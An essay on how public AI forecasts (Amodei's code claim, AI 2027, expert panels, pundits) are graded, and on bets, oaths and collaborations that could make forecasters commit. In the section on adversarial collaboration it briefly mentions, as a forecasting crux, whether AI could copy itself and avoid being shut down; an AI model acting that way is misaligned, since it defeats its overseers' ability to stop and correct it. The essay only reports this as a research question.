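In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is about as well known as anyone in the field, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and that it might be writing essentially all of it within 12 months. Several people have checked this forecast without asking him to bet.

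People checking Amodei's forecast about AI-written code first had to decide what he meant. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, charitably treated it as a forecast about Anthropic's own code. Seven months after making the forecast, Amodei spoke to the businessman Marc Benioff, and several articles reported him as saying that AI was indeed writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. Redwood Research thought the articles had summarised him fairly but that the claim was untrue. Taylor judged the forecast false "in the relevant sense", and added that the number of lines, for example, isn't a relevant measure.

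By January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, was saying that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). If that is accurate, the 90% that Amodei predicted came late, but he was roughly right about what might happen within 12 months, at least at his own company and by a generous measure. Outsiders can't inspect the code, so they mostly have to rely on what Anthropic's staff say.

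This pattern fits a rule of thumb from the writer Benjamin Todd. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had predicted. He concluded that when leaders of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. A forecast that misses its deadline can therefore still be more useful than one too vague to be proved wrong.

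Amodei made a similar forecast at the Davos meeting in January 2026, where Observer reports he said AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering "end-to-end". Anyone grading this in 2027 will have to decide what counts as most software engineering, and whether the work is still "end-to-end" if a human approves the result.

### Scorecards for named people

At least one website keeps a public tally of such forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 12 in August 2026, most of them by famous people. Five had been settled, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses were Amodei's forecast about code, Hinton's about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

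The forecast counted as a hit is Yudkowsky's, that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. AI did win gold, but Yudkowsky had given this only a 16% chance. His Brier score is 0.84² = 0.71, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%, but better than the 0.85 Christiano got by saying 8%. A tally of hits and misses can't show these differences because it leaves out the probabilities.

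The site marks Hinton's forecast as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That number isn't a direct test of his forecast, which was about how well AI would do the work. The forecast may well have failed on those terms too.

Some forecasters grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends with predictions that each name an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the next year's edition grades them. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions, a hit rate of 48% if partial hits don't count as hits. This record is unusually open, but we can't tell how good it is because the predictions don't include probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if each prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, but poor if each had a 90% chance.

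Grading your own predictions also involves judgement. *State of AI Report* (2026) counts two of its ten predictions from 2025 as hits, three as misses and five as partial hits, and advises readers to treat the partial ones "with appropriate suspicion". *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. The forecaster decided that AI had clearly proved this wrong, then checked and found the case more ambiguous than they had assumed.

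### How the *AI 2027* team graded itself

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has published the most detailed self-assessment. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast AI progressed compared with the scenario. A value of 1 means reality kept pace, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. Brier scores wouldn't work because the scenario describes a single course of events and doesn't give a probability for each step.

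In February 2026 the team put the overall pace at about 65%. The results for individual predictions varied a lot:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |

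The headline figure depended on how the team averaged these results. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. Although the higher figures would have made it look better, the team preferred the category average because 7 of its 15 predictions were about computing power, which it didn't want to count so heavily.

One prediction, about how long a coding task AI would be able to complete, received two grades because the graph the team had published contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph and 104% of the pace in the forecasting model that the graph was meant to show. An opponent in a bet would probably have insisted on using the graph, since that was what the team had published.

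One reader objected that *AI 2027* never specified how often companies would update their models, only that they would do so "frequently". In a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, another pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers intended, until something goes wrong.

The AI 2027 team knew that detail would make its scenario easier to fault. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who helped write the scenario, said that vague statements are more likely to be true but that specific ones are valuable even when each is unlikely. A pundit protecting a reputation would keep to vague statements.

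Later assessments of the scenario disagree. Todd, linking to a later update from the team, says events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it greatly overestimated how long a research task AI can complete in practice, and that the gap is growing. Todd relies mostly on benchmarks and revenue, while Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work, which is messier than a test. Both could be right, but they would probably have settled a bet on the scenario differently unless its terms had specified which data to use.

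### Experts who answer as a group

The Forecasting Research Institute runs an expert panel on AI called LEAP. LEAP's members give numerical answers to questions with specific dates, which avoids most of the problems of vague wording.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has published some of his own answers. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have done this. If mathematicians confirm the result, Todd's Brier score for that forecast will be 0.86. He calls his estimate "woefully off".

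It isn't clear whether the institute publishes members' answers under their names. The results that Todd and Taylor quote are for whole groups, such as the experts' forecast that AI would assist with 18% of work hours by 2030. A group result can be used to check the group's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a famous member's own forecast was far above or below it. Members can publish their own answers, as Todd did, but those who did well have more reason to publish them.

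According to Todd, most people underestimated AI over those 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were generally too optimistic. Taylor found that most of the forecasts she graded had overestimated progress in 2025, but she noted that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely than others to expect a lot from AI. Scorecards of the boldest public statements may therefore make forecasters in general look more prone to overestimating AI than they are.

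Sceptics get tested in this way too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict rapid progress in mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus had not bet on it, but Todd's readers can now see how accurate that judgement has been so far.

Prediction markets could also test public figures' claims without their cooperation, but so far they rarely do. In Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus identified 6,797 potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large exchanges. Only 184 tested claims by governments or company heads. Of the money in those 184, two-thirds was in markets about the Epstein files and most of the rest was in markets about Donald Trump. Traders had also bet about $25 million on which companies would have the best AI models on certain dates, but the results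 won't help much in judging forecasts like Clark's.

### What does a bet add?

An opponent has a reason to ask awkward questions before betting. Anyone betting against Clark would have to agree with him on whether his forecast would still count as correct if humans chose the goals, paid for the computers or approved the plan. They would also have to agree on whether the successor must be better than the model that trained it, and on who could check this inside a company that keeps its methods secret. Someone who grades the forecast in 2029 will face the same questions, but by then everyone will know which answers favour Clark.

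Agreed definitions matter even more when people compare forecasters. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as giving AGI about a 50% chance by 2030 and the respected forecasting group Samotsvety as giving it about 28%, and warns that definitions vary. If AGI had a single meaning, Hassabis would score 0.25 whether or not it arrived by 2030, while Samotsvety would score 0.52 if it did and 0.08 if it didn't. But if Hassabis's definition is more demanding than Samotsvety's, both could be right about what they each mean by AGI, and the comparison would be worthless. To bet against each other, they would have to agree on one definition.

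A bet can also cost money for someone who doesn't mean what they say. If Clark believes his 60% and accepts a bet of $1,000 at even odds, he should expect to gain $200 on average. If he privately believes 30%, he should expect to lose $400. A bad Brier score hurts him only if his audience notices it, and most audiences don't. But a score uses the exact probability he gave and doesn't need his consent, while a bet shows only whether his probability is above or below the break-even point.

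### Are investments the real bets?

Some economists think we should look at what people own, not at whether they bet. Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* attributes to Cowen and Smith the view that "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing". Smith argued that the risk of a bet depends on everything else a person owns. This is close to Dourado's excuse for people who already have a lot at stake in their own success, and it would also excuse a sincere forecaster who has most of their savings in AI companies.

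Caplan replied that nobody can infer what people believe from their portfolios, even about finance. Most people leave their investments alone for years while their opinions change. He said that Cowen changes his mind a hundred times a day but has kept the same simple financial strategy. In Caplan's view, people keep their money in separate mental compartments, so the best way to learn what someone thinks about inflation is to ask them to bet on it.

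His readers on Econlib strengthened both sides of the argument. One objected that a portfolio can reveal some beliefs without revealing all of them. Another described how fund managers work backwards from a portfolio to the returns its owner must expect, but said many different beliefs would fit the same portfolio. A third defended the excuse about risk, and added that a bet doesn't prove sincerity either, because the bettor might have made the opposite bet with someone else.

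The excuse about risk is much more plausible for large bets than small ones. A $1,000 bet can't unbalance a billionaire's investments. But as another reader pointed out, Mitt Romney is so rich that a $100 bet wouldn't reveal what he believes.

Clark is a good test of Cowen's view because he has far more money at stake in AI than a bet would require. According to 字母榜, Forbes put his wealth at $15.5 billion in September 2026. Suppose, using invented figures, that a founder's shares would double in value if AI automated AI research by the end of 2028, and would otherwise rise by 20%. The founder gains either way, so keeping the shares doesn't show whether they expect automation. If the shares would instead lose half their value without automation, keeping them would make sense on average only if the founder put the chance of automation above one in three. Even then, we couldn't tell whether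 a founder who kept them believed the chance was 35% or 60%.

Shares can also give their owner a reason to exaggerate. If bold forecasts attract investors, a founder may profit from them long before anyone finds out whether they were right. A bet on the same forecast would at least give the founder something to lose if the forecast proved wrong.

An investment tests a dated forecast best when it would make sense only if the forecast were true. In 2025 Yudkowsky joked that five more years of humanity would be a lot compared with what the AI industry expects. Taylor reads Yudkowsky's follow-up as meaning that he would invest more for the long term if he thought superintelligence was five years away. Someone who stops saving for retirement because they expect the world to end has backed their forecast with money, although other people would have to see their accounts to know that.

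A career choice usually tests a forecast even less precisely. When Clark left his reporting job at Bloomberg in August 2016, he told a colleague that AI mattered more than anything else and that he wanted to put it first. He gave up a secure profession for a field that few people paid attention to, and the move made him extremely rich. But he would have had the same reason to leave whether he expected AI to automate its own research in 2028 or in 2045.

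## What arrangements could get well-known forecasters to commit themselves?

Anyone who wants public figures to commit themselves can try to make losing hurt less, make winning worth more, or make refusing more embarrassing. The break-even formula shows how much each would help. Let R be the value of the standing that a forecaster loses by refusing, which the earlier versions took to be zero. The bet is then worth accepting when

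p > (S + L − R) / (2S + G + L).

The famous forecaster in the earlier example had a $1,000 stake, a possible gain in reputation worth $5,000 and a possible loss worth $50,000, so they needed to be 89% sure. If they are really 70% sure, any one of these changes would bring them to the point of accepting:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation lost by losing (L) | $50,000 | $13,000 |
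| Reputation gained by winning (G) | $5,000 | about $20,900 |
| Reputation lost by refusing (R) | $0 | $11,100 |

The smallest change is in R, because it would apply every time the forecaster refused, while the loss would apply only 30% of the time and the gain only 70% of the time.

### Promising not to shame the loser

Caplan's *The Bettor's Oath* (Econlib, 2012) sets out a pledge modelled on one in *Game of Thrones*. People who take it promise to give probabilities whenever asked and, when challenged, to bet on their words, refine them or withdraw them. They also promise that if they win, they will not shame the loser, whom Caplan considers far more honourable than people who never bet.

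Caplan meant this to lower L, but a winner's promise doesn't bind observers, some of whom gloated when Murphy lost his bet on inflation. Victory laps by the winner also remind people of who lost. Caplan defended them in *Betting Rules* as a far lesser evil than the constant self-congratulation of pundits who never specify what would count as a victory.

Another part of the oath could even raise L. Bettors promise to declare any reservations when they make the bet and, if they lose, to admit defeat and never protest that they were "really right". That rules out most of the excuses that Tetlock's experts relied on. Cowen never took the oath, but it would have barred his remarks about the employment rate.

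Readers of Econlib (2016) disagreed about how much shame the oath removes. One thought that public humiliation was the real penalty for a bad bet and the reason bets mean anything. Another replied that Caplan had used the oath to shield himself from that humiliation. If the first reader is right, an oath that removed all the shame would make small bets easier to accept but less informative.

There is little sign that the oath has recruited anyone famous. One of Caplan's readers signed it in the comments, and another later started a Facebook group for oath-takers. More than a year after the oath appeared, Caplan was still complaining about how hard it was to get "wrong people" to bet (Carden 2013). Art Carden, another economist, proposed a bet that there would be a betting norm within ten years, though he wanted favourable odds.

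One of the first readers to comment on the oath warned that if you promise to bet on everything you say, the people who accept will mostly be those who know better. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 claims and 17 of them are right. If only well-informed readers respond, they will challenge only the three mistakes, and someone who is 85% accurate will lose every bet. This is a bigger problem for famous people, because a larger audience contains more experts. Another reader answered that people should say less about things they aren't sure enough to bet on.

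### Hiding the forecast, or only the failures

Anonymity removes nearly all of L, but it also removes G, and few of the pundits in Gardner's survey wanted anonymity. Keeping a bet secret until it is settled would preserve the credit for winning and stop people from betting just for the early publicity. But someone other than the bettors would have to hold the terms and publish them whatever the result, or the losers would stay quiet.

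Tabarrok (2012), in *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, suggested one such arrangement for Nate Silver, who was forecasting that year's US election. A blind trust would bet part of Silver's salary on a side chosen at random, and reveal the bet only after the election. Silver would have no reason to hope that either candidate won. Losing would also hardly embarrass him, since he wouldn't have chosen the side.

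Unfortunately, the trust would also give him no financial reason to forecast well. Whatever the odds, one side's expected gain in a bet equals the other's expected loss, so taking a side at random is worth nothing on average, whether Silver's forecast is excellent or terrible.

At Tetlock's 2015 seminar, which Edge transcribed, the internet activist Wael Ghonim proposed publishing only a forecaster's successes, because he thought people love to announce that they were right and are put off by the risk of being wrong. Someone who correctly forecast the course of Syria's civil war would have that on their profile. Only the organisers would see that person's mistakes, and they would give the person's next forecast less weight in the group's estimate. Tetlock said the proposal reminded him of a laboratory box that gives animals rewards and no punishments. Ghonim asked why Thomas Friedman would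 refuse to take part on those terms.

He may be right that Friedman wouldn't. With no money at stake and L at zero, the break-even probability is also zero, so if they don't mind the time it takes, anyone with some chance of being right gains by taking part. The group's estimate could also be good, because the organisers would use everyone's full record.

The public, however, could no longer tell good forecasters from bad ones. Someone who answers 20 questions and is right 70% of the time would have 14 successes on their profile, and so would someone who guesses on 28 questions and is right half the time. The scheme also wouldn't discourage wild forecasts, since a person who makes 100 of them, each with a 5% chance, can expect about five astonishing successes. Pundits already benefit when people forget their failures, and this scheme would add a tournament's authority to the successes that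 remain. Publishing the number of questions each person had answered would solve the problem, but it would also reveal how many they got wrong.

Stewart Brand, who had spent 25 years as a professional futurist, wanted almost the opposite. He asked for a place to record his forecasts so that he could revisit the ones he got wrong, perhaps with a group of people whose opinions he valued. This lowers L by letting forecasters choose their audience. They might learn a lot, but other people would learn nothing about whom to trust.

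### Many forecasts in place of one

In *What a Bet Shows*, Caplan compares a single bet to a tennis match and a betting record to a tennis ranking. The better player can easily lose a match, but luck has much less effect on a ranking.

Suppose that a forecaster is right 70% of the time. They will lose a single even-money bet 30% of the time. If they make 21 independent bets, the chance that they lose the majority is the sum, for k from 11 to 21, of

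C(21, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7²¹⁻ᵏ,

where C(21, k) is the number of ways to pick which k bets they lose. This comes to 2.6%. They should still expect to lose about six of the bets, and they are almost certain to lose at least one. The arrangement therefore lowers L only if the audience looks at the total. A critic can always quote the worst miss.

AI forecasts also aren't independent, because many of them depend on how fast AI improves overall. Suppose the forecaster has a 70% chance of being right about the overall pace. If they're right, they have an 85% chance of winning each bet; otherwise, they have a 35% chance. Their chance of winning any particular bet is still 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 70%. But their chance of losing the majority of 21 bets is now about 28%, only slightly lower than their 30% chance of losing a single bet.

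Forecasters could add questions that depend less on the pace of progress, such as which countries will regulate AI or where companies will build data centres. This would protect their reputations better, but it would test their general judgement more than the claim they are famous for.

It also matters who picks the questions. At the seminar, Jennifer Jacquet pointed out that tournament volunteers could skip any question they liked, while Friedman has to write every week. Mellers replied that Friedman also chooses his subject. A forecaster who chooses the questions could pick only near-certainties and be right 95% of the time. In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan denies that he wins by taking the consensus view, which he thinks tends to be "innumerate and paranoid" on interesting questions. Readers could judge such claims more easily if other people gave probabilities for the same questions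 before anyone knew the answers.

### Making success worth more

AI Magazine tried to raise G by treating each bet as a peer-reviewed publication, but still had to recruit its bettors in person. In 2021 the editors also tried to reduce the work involved by proposing five bets for others to take up. One was that AI would reliably detect fake news by 2030. Another was that within three years very large models would prove too expensive for what they achieved.

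Welty and colleagues planned to settle the column's bets by counting how many papers at major AI conferences supported each side. This avoids disputes over who won, but it measures what researchers believe, so a researcher who was right when the field was wrong would lose the bet. A publication is also worth much more to a junior researcher than to someone who already has hundreds or who runs a company.

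Dean Kamen, an inventor at Tetlock's seminar, suggested a contest with a $10 million prize for the closest forecast. He noted that Tetlock's volunteers were working 20 to 40 hours a week for $250, so a large prize might not be needed to attract people who enjoy forecasting, though it might attract some who don't. But a prize for only the closest forecast would encourage people to give answers that few others give, for the reason Laster and colleagues worked out, so their forecasts would be a poor guide to what they believe.

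The political writer Richard Hanania once expected prediction markets to show which pundits to listen to, but he now thinks money alone has failed to do this. Trading has boomed since the US government effectively allowed it, but he says the profits go mostly to a tiny group of skilled or automated traders. He argues that smart people have better uses for their money than a zero-sum market, especially one that takes years to pay out. He would combine money with prestige. For example, the exchange Polymarket could pay for a forecasting centre at a major university, led by someone like Hanson or Tetlock, to test how well different ideologies predict events.

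Hanania says only that this is worth trying. One of his readers gave a less flattering explanation for the pundits' absence, saying that forecasting is hard and the skills that make a pundit popular have little to do with it. If so, prestige for accuracy would mostly attract good forecasters who are not yet famous. Pundits who expect to do badly gain little from a larger prize because they probably won't win it.

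A more modest way to raise G is to find an opponent of equal standing, as most of the famous people who bet on AI have done. Losing to a peer is also less humiliating than losing to a stranger. Such a bet tests their forecasts just as well, although it can't show whether either of them is better than an unknown outsider.

### Naming the people who refuse

Kamen also wanted to embarrass the pundits who refused to enter. Once the contest was popular, a newspaper or a comedian such as Jon Stewart could point out that five famous pundits with opinions on everything hadn't entered. People might then ask whether those pundits had any record of being right. Mellers called the prize the carrot and the shame the stick, and thought it necessary to make "the Tom Friedmans of the world" feel bad enough to join.

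Tetlock hoped that others would follow once a few high-status people had joined, much as in the unravelling argument. But he admitted that leading pundits have little reason to go first. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that calm forecasters could improve public debate much while politically motivated people "shout a lot louder".

The best-known attempt to do this with an AI forecast had no visible effect. Musk never answered Marcus's open letters, and his followers don't seem to have minded, so R was probably close to zero. A contest with many entrants might embarrass people more than one persistent critic. Hanania believes prediction markets have already made wild forecasts less common, because listeners can now ask why the pundit doesn't bet, but he offers only his impression.

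If shaming did work, it would reward challengers who offer bad terms. Suppose that a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance, and a challenger demands that they put up $9,000 against $1,000. Ignoring G and L, the forecaster should expect to lose

0.4 × 9,000 − 0.6 × 1,000 = $3,000.

If a forecaster values the reputation they would lose by refusing at $4,000, they should accept the bet even though they would lose $3,000 on average. The challenger would gain that $3,000 just by threatening to embarrass them. Accepting would also mislead the audience, who might assume that the forecaster was at least 90% sure.

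In 2009, the economist Greg Mankiw challenged Krugman to bet on how strongly the US economy would recover. One reader of Econlib (2009) called the proposal "baloney" and thought Krugman was right to ignore it. Another answered that finding a better measure is part of betting. Sumner, on Econlib, compares this kind of pressure to boys daring a friend to pull a girl's ponytail and calling him a coward when he refuses, though he might be refusing out of politeness or kindness rather than fear.

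A fairer list would include only people who refused odds based on their own stated probability. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance has little reason to object to even odds on it, though they might still object to the wording. The list could also record counter-offers, to distinguish Alexander, who proposed a later date to deBoer, from people who never replied. Someone neutral would have to judge the terms. Even then, forecasters could avoid the list by never giving a probability, so it might make forecasts vaguer.

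### Opponents who agree in advance what would change their minds

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than usual, but 27 said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

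One reason may be that hardly anyone loses. About a third of the scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, but none said that the results had favoured their opponent, and Isch and colleagues knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted complete defeat. This lowers L but makes the test less decisive than a bet. All 29 scholars came from finished or nearly finished projects, and people who suspect their theory is weak may never take part. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its leading advocates refuse.

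The largest effort of this kind on AI risk took place in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an almost permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100 and 11 who thought it very unlikely. The worried group were mostly AI safety researchers, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $150,000 for the project, or about $6,800 per participant.

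The participants spent eight weeks debating online and summarising each other's views in video calls. With the organisers, they came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, they expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

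The discussions did little to change the forecasts. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to governments' and the public's new interest in AI risk rather than to their opponents' arguments.

Rosenberg and colleagues gave every participant an alias, which kept L close to zero, so the project is weak evidence about whether famous people would do the same under their own names. Because of the aliases, the public also won't be able to check in 2030 whether a particular sceptic has changed their mind as promised. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because peers would be reacting to new evidence, but some participants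 may have been reluctant to disagree with their own side.

Named opponents tried something similar in 2025. The AI 2027 team expects AI to transform the world within about a decade. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect its effects to spread gradually, as electricity's did. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* recounts that the two sides had already debated each other in public, so they weren't avoiding confrontation.

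At a workshop that July, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* describes what the two sides agreed on. Both thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, and both thought strong AGI (AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper) would probably not arrive before 2029.

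Two prominent camps can therefore disagree completely about the long run and still have almost nothing to bet on for several years, however little they fear losing. Both camps did make some commitments under their own names. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, and said they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. The AI 2027 team gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, but didn't say what would make them give up their view.

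The two sides said they were working together on measures that could show earlier which future was coming. It isn't clear whether they have finished any. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), but none of its 18 authors helped write *AI 2027*.
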